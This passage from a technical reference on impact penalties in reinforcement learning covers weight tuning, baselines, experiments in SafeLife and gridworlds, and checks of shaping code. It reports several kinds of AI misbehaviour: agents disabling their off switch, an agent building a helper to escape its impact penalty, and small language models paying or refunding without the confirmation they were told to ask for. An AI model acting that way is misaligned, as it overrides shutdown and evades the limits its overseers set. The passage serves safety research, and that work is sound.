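Many useful actions open up new options, and Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising these gains can discourage desirable changes more than penalising only losses would. Penalising gains can also cause offsetting. Rescuing the vase from the belt adds options and permanently removes none. If only losses count and there is no discounting, the rescue incurs no penalty even under the inaction baseline, so the agent has no penalty to escape by putting the vase back.

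### Setting the weight

At the fork, the penalty takes 1.9λ off the short route's return, and any λ above 0.9 protects the vase. The designer can't choose a huge λ, because the penalty also applies to changes the task requires, and once λ is large enough the best policy is to do nothing.

There may be no intermediate λ that makes the agent choose a careful plan. In an invented example, a careful plan earns 4 with a total deviation of 3, a reckless plan earns 10 with a deviation of 5, and doing nothing earns 0 with no deviation. The careful plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1.33, and it beats the reckless plan only if λ is above 3. The agent follows the reckless plan when λ is below 2 and does nothing when it is above 2. The measure ranks the plans correctly by impact, but no weight in the sum makes the careful plan the best choice, just as none did for the middle treasure in Deep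 Sea Treasure.

If the careful plan's deviation were 1.9, that plan would be best for λ between 1.94 and 2.11. A designer who started with λ at 3 and halved it until the agent did something useful would go straight from inaction to the reckless plan. Lindner and colleagues warn about jumps like this. With any fixed step size, the designer may skip the whole range of good values.

The range of weights that favour the careful plan widens when the deviation measure separates the plans more sharply. If the reckless plan had a deviation of 50, the careful plan would be best at weights from about 0.12 to 2.11, and gradually lowering the weight would find it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends the equivalent procedure of starting with a tiny impact budget and raising it only until the agent is useful. The essay concedes a reader's point that greedy people would be tempted to keep raising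 the budget.

For AUP, an upper limit on the penalty weight λ can be worked out in advance for Turner and colleagues' test tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing is λ. If the goal is worth 1, the last move earns 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. This limit comes from the penalty on stopping and is unrelated to harm along the way.

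A program can also adjust the weight while the agent is in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. In their system, the agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times a penalty for departing from a cautious default. The weight then changes by

λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

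where the loss is between 0 and 1 and α is the target rate. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation.

In the long run, the average loss stays at or below the target. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how situations arise, but it requires that a sufficiently large λ leads to harmless behaviour. Somebody also has to recognise each loss when it occurs. The method controls the rate of harm, so it suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally.

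### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines take doing nothing as the norm, which is a poor choice on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing for a few seconds crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, since a crash is the default at every moment, the stepwise penalty wouldn't stop the agent from spilling coffee in the car. If the measure counts every change, keeping the car on the road is also a large deviation. The baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the agent took the wheel from a person while the car was moving at speed.

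Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, the baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, and serves to filter out events the agent didn't cause. This is a fair account of responsibility, but it doesn't help the car's designer, who can't use the default as a standard of care.

A baseline such as "follow the road" would work for the car, but a designer has to write a new one for each kind of task. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simple, unambitious policy and using it instead of the no-op. Another possible baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare other agents with such an agent, though as a standard for performance, not impact.

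However, a fixed human baseline may be out of date after a few years, because people change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's influence against what the person would do without the adviser, and warns that unaided skill declines with disuse.

### Small actions in a chaotic world

In many environments, the effects of a small disturbance grow and spread over time. A robot that crosses a garden may change which day it rains next month. Every action then seems to have a huge impact when the resulting states are compared one by one with those of a world in which the robot stood still. Lindner and colleagues argue that a large penalty weight λ makes such an agent do nothing, while a small one permits real harm as well as incidental changes. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting distant consequences.

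Describing the world more coarsely doesn't fully solve the problem, because a change in the weather shows up even in a coarse description. Another option is to compare probabilities instead of single runs. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% whether or not the robot moves. Two independent runs will differ in whether it rains about 42% of the time, but the probabilities are the same. Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that had implemented this.

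Probabilities alone don't show how bad a change is. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes this point about total variation, a standard distance between distributions. Raising the chance of rain from 30% to 40% and raising the chance of a hurricane from 0% to 10% both give a distance of 0.1.

Measures based on options do better here, because a different pattern of rain leaves most goals as attainable as before. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives this reply and holds that impact has nothing to do with the positions of particles.

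### Harmful and harmless change

If the deviation measure registers only the size of a change, the penalty can favour a harmful change over a harmless one. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant, choosing between reactions and paying a penalty for the mass of waste released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions each earn 10, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty weight of λ, the returns are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ. The system releases the toxic waste for any positive λ below 5 and shuts the plant down above 5, so no positive weight makes it choose the oxygen. For the same reason, it would have no incentive to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

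The designer can give different changes different weights. If the weight is 10 for each tonne of toxic waste and 0 for oxygen, the harmless reaction scores higher at any positive λ. But this requires a list of what matters, which the general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm directly. Its reward is the outcome minus β times the harm rate, with harm measured relative to a reference action. For example, surgery on a patient with early-stage disease may cause complications that a less invasive treatment would avoid. This approach suits medicine, where doctors already record whether patients do better or worse, but a household robot has no such record for everything it might disturb.

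Researchers disagree about how much an impact penalty must reflect human values. In a comment on Victoria Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote an early proposal for low-impact AI, argued that the penalty must distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that has flown off. Krakovna replied that a measure based on options already does this, because killing a pedestrian removes far more options than scaring off a pigeon does.

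Turner partly agreed with Armstrong. He accepted that some harms depend on what people value, and that others, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, happen too far away to affect the agent's own options. But he thinks the more important purpose of an impact measure is to stop a very capable agent from gaining catastrophic power, and he expects this to be possible without knowing what people value.

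### Building a helper

Armstrong also raised an objection that applies to that purpose. Stepwise AUP compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing. Suppose the agent builds a helper that pursues the task freely and also restrains the agent, so that the agent can achieve equally little whatever it does. If the attainable return is 2 after every action, including the no-op, the penalty is 0 from then on, however much the helper changes the environment.

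Krakovna answered that the agent doesn't escape the penalty altogether. A rollout from the moment the agent finishes building the helper includes everything the helper does afterwards, so the agent receives the penalty for that impact when it builds the helper. This depends on a model that can predict the helper's behaviour.

Turner's answer was to make the agent's own task reward the only auxiliary reward. If the penalty counts only gains, a helper that makes the agent better at its task then raises the quantity that the penalty measures. The agent's best return under the penalised reward can equal but never exceed its best return from the task reward alone, so a penalty that limits how well the agent can do at its task also limits its best penalised return.

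Armstrong found a way around this as well. The agent could program the helper to restrain the agent for one turn if the agent finishes building it on time, and to start work immediately if the agent finishes one turn late. Building for a turn then leaves the same expected task return as doing nothing for a turn, so building the helper never incurs a penalty.

Turner accepted that an agent can undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions, but he expected a better definition of inaction to solve the problem. Armstrong later compared several kinds of penalty and found that a helper could neutralise all of them under the stepwise baseline. When the baseline was inaction since the start, most of the penalties still worked, with the main exception being the penalty on gains in the agent's own power.

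## What experiments on avoiding side effects found

The arguments about baselines and deviation measures lead to predictions about how each kind of penalty should fail. Researchers tested most of these predictions between 2018 and 2020 on grids small enough for a program to list every state, and the penalties largely failed as predicted. In larger environments, penalties reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them, and the size of the reduction varied a lot from task to task.

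### Four small grids

Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three deviation measures and tested them on the sushi, vase and box tasks described earlier. They also tested two of the baselines on a fourth task, in which an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal unless the agent disables the switch. The agents used tabular Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. A score hidden from the agent was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the harmful behaviour. The results are averages over 20 runs.

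| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | only without discounting | fail | pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
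| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, every change | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail | not run |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | pass | pass | pass | not run |

The sushi failure was interference and the vase failure was offsetting, both described earlier. With the unreachability penalty, moving the box in any direction brought the maximum penalty, so the agents took the shortest path and pushed the box into the corner.

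No penalty using the starting-state or inaction baseline passed all four tasks. Under the inaction baseline, an agent penalised only for irreversible losses left the rescued vase alone but disabled the off switch, while an agent penalised for every change did the opposite. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tasks with results. Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch result for this baseline because their rollout method assumed a deterministic environment, and the off-switch task is not deterministic.

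Only the box and off-switch tasks show a penalty preventing harm that an agent trained on the task reward alone would have caused. In the sushi task, where the safe and harmful routes tie, and in the vase task, an agent with no penalty already did well, so passing either of these mostly means that the penalty did no damage.

The tuning also favoured the penalties. For each penalty and task, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score. A designer who had that score could use it as the reward and wouldn't need a penalty. The failures are therefore firmer evidence than the passes, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked, while a pass means only that at least one did. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

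### Removing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on five grids. In two, the shortest path to the goal does damage, by pushing a box into a corner in one and bumping into a person pacing back and forth in the other. In the other three, the agent can disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. They then changed one part of the penalty at a time.

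| Agent | Box | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
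| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Every version of the penalty passed the first two tasks, so preventing ordinary damage depended little on the penalty's design. The design mattered more for side effects caused by the penalty itself, because the choice of baseline determined whether the agent put the vase back or stopped the pallet.

In the off-switch test, which was the most demanding, the best outcome is for the agent to accept shutdown and never reach its goal. An agent did this only if its penalty counted gained options as well as lost ones and its comparison extended far enough ahead to include the shutdown. The version without planning left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, a weight at which it never finishes a task.

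Relative reachability failed two tasks because Turner and colleagues ran it in its original form, which uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only losses of reachability. They expect it to pass all five tasks if it uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes gains as well as losses. If so, the baseline and the kinds of change penalized matter more than the choice between reachability and utility. More recently, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopted the stepwise baseline for its side-effect penalty.

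AUP's auxiliary rewards were random, and five of them were enough to prevent the side effect in the box task. Turner and colleagues take this as support for their idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are linked. The result is weaker evidence for larger worlds, because the grid has only a few dozen states. A random reward function gives each of them a separate value, including each state with the box in the corner, so even a few functions can be affected by the damage.

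The planning agents in this study had perfect models too, and looked nine steps ahead. The agent without planning learned only from experience and still passed four of the five tasks, so avoiding the ordinary side effects did not require a perfect model, at least on grids of this size.

### Choosing the weight without the hidden score

In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues set the weight to the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward. They did this without looking at side effects, so a designer could copy the method. They also used the agent's own experience to estimate what would happen if it did nothing, and found that a perfect model gave similar results.

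In this study, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal and taking the sushi now requires a detour, so the routes no longer tie. Two harder tasks come from the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent must collect two or three coins with boxes in the way, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode or, for sushi, the number of times the agent interfered.

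| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

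The reward for being able to return to the start prevented harm only in tasks that needed no irreversible step. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so in the coin tasks the agent lost this reward whatever it did, which left it no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task reward still differed between collecting a coin and trapping a box. Adding the imaginary reference agent stopped the interference with the sushi and did not change the other results.

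The exact agents settled on the policies that were optimal according to a separate planning calculation. Their safe behaviour therefore came from a change in which policy was optimal, not from an accident of training.

The neural network was less reliable, and its advantage shrank as the tasks grew. It reduced side effects by 88% with one vase, 78% with one box, 73% with two coins and 65% with three coins. For the network, Krakovna and colleagues also relaxed the rule for choosing the weight, accepting 90% of the full task reward. But the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, so larger tasks need some approximation of this kind.

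Other approaches to safe learning have the same difficulty with scale. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) survey methods that use a mathematical certificate to keep a system stable or inside a safe region. They name environments with many dimensions or hidden information as the main barrier to wider use.

### A larger and less predictable world

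*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes that earlier work on side effects had mostly used grids simple enough to solve with a table of values. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the board.

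The agent earns points for creating living cells in marked squares or for removing red ones. Between these lie green patterns, which earn no points and are often fragile. To measure side effects, the program runs the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished, and does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. It then averages the positions of the green cells in each run and calculates how far the cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. Because it compares averages, random changes that would have happened anyway count for little.

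Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers use this measure only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, but that would not show whether it could avoid harm that nobody had listed. Their agents, trained with PPO, did well at the tasks but caused large side effects. A simple impact penalty made them safe only in limited cases.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife. Random reward functions over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward each action made attainable. The penalty used these learned values to compare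 the chosen action with doing nothing, so it needed no simulator.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | AUP's task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy | 27.8% | higher |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Creating patterns, random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about equal |

They tuned the settings only on the easy task and reused them for the others, so the last three rows are a better guide to what a designer could expect in a new task. The results in the first row also depend on the levels used. When they ran the same default settings on three new sets of levels for the easy task, just over half of the side effects remained, with 98% of the task reward.

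A cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When only the agent changes the board, this number is close to the hidden measure of side effects. When new cells appeared at random, the penalty also counted changes the agent hadn't caused. The agent then wandered and usually earned no reward, much as expected from the arguments about the starting-state baseline.

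In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. A further experiment gave the agent a new level in every episode. Side effects increased with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO without a penalty. Adding more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids, but here the results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers, who could not explain them.

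### Sweeping the penalty weight

In the AUP experiments, the penalty weight rose gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, examines this transition more closely, using sweeps over the weight of a side-effect penalty in three SafeLife tasks.

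In the pattern-removal task, small values of the weight λ made hardly any difference. The agent's performance fell quickly once λ reached about 0.35, but its side effects dropped to nearly zero only at higher weights, because by then the agent had stopped doing the task. The article found no intermediate weight that gave both good performance and few side effects.

An earlier example in this reference had a similar result because no weight could make the careful plan optimal. The sweep can't show whether that is the cause here. A careful policy may have been optimal at some weight but never found, because a half-trained agent lacks the skill to remove the red patterns while avoiding every green one. A designer adjusting the weight would see the same result in either case.

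In the pattern-creation task, every agent scored worse than one that does nothing. The score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps. Doing nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. An agent that earned a reward of 1 instantly would score 100, and side effects of 0.5 would cancel all of it. The verdict therefore depends on the factor of 200, which somebody had to choose.

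This result is compatible with AUP's success on a version of the same task. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli compared their agent with an unpenalised one. If the unpenalised agent's side effects are very large, an agent that causes 39% of them may still do more harm than good by a strict standard. Both comparisons are valid, but a designer deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs to compare it with doing nothing.

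The third task was navigation, in which the agent can reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that grow back. Larger penalties usually reduced the damage, but it stayed substantial, and the agent didn't reliably learn to go through the yellow region at any penalty weight. The effects of walking through the two regions look alike until the yellow cells grow back.

The sweeps also include an unintended example of how a potential affects learning. SafeLife's task reward for each move is the change in the board's value, so an agent that creates a pattern and then accidentally destroys it gains points and then loses them. With a discount close to 1, the gain and loss nearly cancel, and an agent that can't yet keep a pattern alive gets almost no reward for making one. The article used a discount of 0.97 for this task, which makes a loss 20 moves later count for only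 54% as much, so that these agents could still learn from the reward for creating patterns.

### Keeping a robot arm away from pillars

In a November 2026 study, Hao added a field around two pillars. The study is one of the clearest recent tests of a term meant to change the optimum. Hao states that the field isn't potential-based, for the reason explained earlier. Unlike an impact penalty, the field covers one hazard the designer knew about.

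The arm had trained with 30 mm pillars that it couldn't see. The table shows how often it reached the target without a collision as the pillars got wider. The first and last rows are averages over 30 training runs, and the middle two are averages over 10.

| Safety terms | Smallest gap in training | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
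| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 and field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The field made no significant difference to safe success at the training radius (p = 0.44). It helped only when the environment differed from training, so a designer who compared the two arms under training conditions would have seen little reason to accept the longer path.

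The full reward also included a penalty for rising above the pillars, so Hao ran a version that kept this penalty and removed only the horizontal field. The gap fell to 8.4 mm, which shows that the field produced the margin. The result held with two other learning algorithms. Even when the arm's observations included the pillars, it still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius without the field.

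The arm followed the same path whatever the pillar's radius, so increasing the radius by 25 mm shrank the gap by 25 mm. The arm had not learned to account for pillar size. The field had given it a fixed margin that was large enough for the pillars in the test.

The field also reduced harm during training. The median run had no collisions after about 15,000 steps, compared with 127,500 without the field. In the lava grid, by contrast, every properly built potential came with more early deaths. The two set-ups differ too much to compare directly, but a term that changes the optimum can evidently also help an agent that is still learning.

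With the field, the arm reached fewer of its targets by the end of training (93.5%, compared with 99.0% without it). Doubling the field's weight kept 3 of 10 runs from learning to reach the target. The simulation also let the arm pass straight through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 per step, which exaggerates how badly the arm without the field did. Hao chose this rule because, when collisions ended the episode, the arm without the field collided in every training episode. He didn't compare the field with a constrained method, which could in principle limit how close the arm gets to the pillars.

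### Penalties for named harms in medicine and text

Early clinical trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trained an agent to choose doses for simulated patients, with and without a penalty for severe toxic reactions. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference in results comes from the penalty.

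With the penalty, the agent identified the right dose in 56% of trials, and 18% of patients were classed as unsafe. Without it, the agent was right in about 60% of trials, but the unsafe share rose to between 32% and 36%, and the average number of severe reactions rose from 6.5 to more than 9. The penalty therefore roughly halved the unsafe share but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. It also made the agent stop 3.5% of trials by mistake, compared with less than 1% without it. The averages cover only five training runs, but designers need this kind of trade-off estimate to set a penalty's weight. None of the SafeLife studies could give one in terms that people care about outside the game.

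Language models can also stop attempting a task when penalties are too large. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model trained to write text, with separate penalties for repetition, copying, lack of variety and empty answers. A single answer could incur several penalties at once, and together they outweighed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model ended up echoing familiar text. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance between penalties and rewards. The failure resembles that of the SafeLife agent that stopped moving, although these penalties were for poor writing rather than side effects.

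Overman and Bayati tested their method, which is derived from AUP, on language-model agents that edited code and played text-based games. The rate of violations stayed close to the target they had set. The method works while the agent is in use, so these results show that a penalty can restrain an agent from outside, but not what a model would learn from the penalty in training.

### When careful habits don't transfer to new tools

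Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, measured side effects in small language models that use office software. They labelled each tool as read-only, reversible or irreversible. Sending an email and deleting an event, for example, are irreversible. The models had instructions to ask before any irreversible action. A program then replayed each session and counted the times the model hadn't asked, so the measurement needed no human judge.

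A model with 4 billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After further training on correct examples, it took none and completed 99% of the tasks, up from 53%. The training also carried over to new kinds of requests that used the same office tools.

The habit of asking before acting did not carry over to shopping tasks. In 547 of these tasks, with tools that the model had never seen, the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times. The trained versions did so 24 to 37 times, although they completed more tasks. Three other small models also got worse, going from 1 or 2 unconfirmed actions before training to between 6 and 45 afterwards. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of particular tools. Writing each tool's effect into its description and varying the names during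 training lowered the count only from 24 to 19, which was not a significant change.

They also trained the model on examples of what not to do, which is closer to a penalty. Two methods that made bad actions less likely reduced the unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 16. A third, which trained the model to prefer a good action over a bad one, reduced them to 5. But the share of shopping tasks completed fell from 84% to between 63% and 71%, and none of the three methods improved the results on new office requests. The trade-off seems similar to the one in SafeLife, though these experiments used no reward and no λ.

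For the designer of a safety term, the more useful finding is the contrast between the office and the shop. In the office, the model behaved perfectly on the harms it had trained on, but in the shop it behaved worse than before on harms of the same type under new names. General impact penalties are meant to close this gap, because they measure lost options instead of relying on a list of harms. The SafeLife agents faced patterns that nobody had described to them, but always in the same game with the same rules. Kovalenko and Redchych's test, with new tools and a count of irreversible actions, would be harder for an impact penalty to pass.

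### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained agents on both an impact penalty and the same penalty rewritten as a potential. The lava study tested a warning in the form of a potential, but did not test a plain penalty on the same squares.

The theorem already settles the comparison for a fully trained agent, because adding a potential doesn't change which policies are optimal. The experiments matter for agents that stop short of the optimum, which includes every agent in SafeLife. A potential can reduce their side effects only by changing what they learn in the time available, while a penalty can also make a safer policy optimal.

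Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that their AUP penalty may have acted partly as a shaping reward, even though it contained no information about the task. The AUP agent began learning the task 1.1 million steps late but matched the unpenalised agent's reward by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps of practice. The unpenalised agent had needed 2 million.

If they are right, some of the reduction in side effects might come from the course of training and could disappear with more training. Training a third group of agents with the potential-based version would show how much of the reduction this explains. This doubt doesn't apply to the exact agents in the future-task experiments, because they had reached the optimal policy, but the largest task those agents could handle had only two boxes and two coins.

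## Checking that an implementation does what is claimed for it

The invariance guarantee applies to a formula, and training code can depart from that formula without raising an error. As Bahrpeyma notes, a correct proof doesn't establish that a particular program meets the proof's assumptions. Faults in safety terms are especially easy to miss, because several common ones accidentally turn a potential-based term into a penalty. The trained agent then spares the vase, so the term appears to work. A reviewer can find most of these faults before any long training run, starting with a task small enough to solve exactly.

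### Solve a small version

The small version should have few enough states for a program to compute the value of every policy. With five states and three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 policies that always take the same action in a given state. The reviewer computes each policy's values twice, once from the task reward and once from the reward the learner receives. If the term is potential-based, then for every policy, the second value of each state is the first minus Φ(s).

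Checking only that the best policy stays the same can miss a fault. For example, the programmer might leave a potential of 2 on the goal in the corridor from earlier, where the goal is worth 4 and the near square has a potential of 1. From the near square, the direct route is worth 4 without the shaping term and 4 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 4.8 with it, a change of +0.8. Looping forever is worth 0 without the term and −1 with it, a change of −1. The direct route is still best, but the two changes should be equal. They differ by 1.8, which is the discounted potential of the goal, so the size of the error also helps identify the cause.

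The small task should include every kind of event the code handles: good and bad endings, a time limit, an irreversible move and, if the potential depends on subgoals, a change of subgoal.

The reviewer should also repeat the check with different transition probabilities. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the condition that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given task exactly when they differ only by some combination of a potential, a positive scale factor, and reward moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Changing the probabilities exposes the last kind of difference, as in the earlier wet-floor example.

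*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two rewards in a 3-by-3 grid that have the same optimal policies as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ, and the best policy under one of the rewards accepts a penalty of 1 for walking along the top row rather than risk a fall with a penalty of 4. A reviewer who tested only the grid without slipping would conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

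### Log the shaping sum of each episode

The full task is usually too large to solve, but the code can still log the agent's shaping rewards, discounted back to the start of the episode. At every true ending, they should add up to −Φ(s₀), apart from rounding error. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, this holds for each run, so the check also works for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

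| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| An error proportional to γ^T, where T is the episode's length | Nonzero potential at the ending |
| Correct sums at the goal, wrong sums after accidents | One kind of ending lacks the zero rule |
| An error that depends on time spent in high-potential states | Missing or mismatched discount |
| An error only in episodes where the potential changed | Different versions of the potential on arrival and departure |

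One version of the first fault comes from the way training programs store data. They often keep several episodes in one long list, so the entry after an episode's last move is the start of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for processing such lists, warns against using that entry's value as the continuation of an interrupted episode. Shaping code can have the same fault if it uses that entry's potential. In the lava grid, every start has a potential of −1. A 20-step episode with γ = 0.99 should have a shaping sum of 1, but with this fault it would have 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

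The reviewer has to discount the shaping rewards before summing them, because correct code can look wrong otherwise. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted their shortest-path potential, which made it 0 at the start, so the discounted sum should be 0 in every episode that reaches the goal. The undiscounted sums were between −0.10 and −0.16 in those episodes, and between −0.61 and −0.85 in episodes that ran out of time.

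*When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses a cruder check, which flags a reward for inspection if the agent's mean shaped reward is above 0.5 while it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. This is sensible for bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly, but it can also give a false alarm. If the potential starts at −1, the agent collects a discounted shaping reward of 1 in every failed episode. Subtracting the expected −Φ(s₀) from each episode's discounted total before applying the rule removes this false alarm.

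### Test time limits against true endings

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learners and environments, separates two signals. Termination means that the agent has reached a state where the task is over. Truncation means that time ran out and the task could have continued. At a truncation, the shaping sum should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) if the potential keeps its usual value there. The leftover depends heavily on the discount and the time limit:

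| Discount γ | Time limit T | Leftover for a final potential of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 250 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 324 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 324 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

The third row gives the values for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. They calculate that the leftover can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most twice this amount times the largest potential, or about 0.08 if the largest potential has size 1. Raising γ to 0.999 with the same limit makes the possible error almost 20 times larger.

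These figures apply at the start of an episode. A learner also updates its estimates for states just before the cut-off, where discounting hardly reduces the leftover. The reviewer should therefore force a timeout and inspect the target the learner uses to update its estimate.

Suppose time runs out while the agent stands still on a square with a potential of −0.5 and a task value of 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005, and the learner's estimate of the square's shaped value should be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

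| Treatment of the timeout | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usual potential, estimate added | 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.797 | Right if the task continues |
| Zero potential, no estimate | 0.5 | Right if the task really ends |
| Usual potential, no estimate | 0.005 | Wrong |
| Zero potential, estimate added | 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1.292 | Wrong, because the potential counts twice |

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains when to use each correct treatment of a time limit. If the task really ends at the limit, the agent needs to know how much time remains, because otherwise the same state has conflicting targets. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, the learner should add its estimate of the rewards that would have followed the cutoff.

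They also report that, with this mistake, an agent that doesn't know the time often learns well at first and then stops improving, because as it gets better it survives longer and reaches the limit more often. With the estimate added, an agent trained on a simulated hopping robot in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Another boundary to test is the end of a batch of training data, which can fall in the middle of an episode. Neither signal applies in that case, and the next state lies outside the batch, but the shaping term for the last stored move still needs that state's potential.

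### Normalisation, clipping and mismatched discounts

Dividing every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but many training programs divide by a running estimate that changes during training. Suppose the divisor rises from 1 to 1.1 just after the agent at the fork breaks the vase, with Φ = −3 while it is broken. The agent loses 2.7 and then gets back only 3/1.1, which is 2.45 after discounting, so a penalty of about 0.25 remains. This error shrinks as the divisor settles.

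Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately. The reviewer should also log the shaping sum before and after rescaling, to find out which part of the code causes an error.

Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a fixed limit, does lasting damage. If the code clips each total reward to between −1 and 1, the fork looks like this:

| Reward | Short route (breaks vase) | Long route | Agent takes |
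|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, clipped | 0.9 | 0.729 | short route |
| Task reward plus potential, clipped | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.729 | long route |

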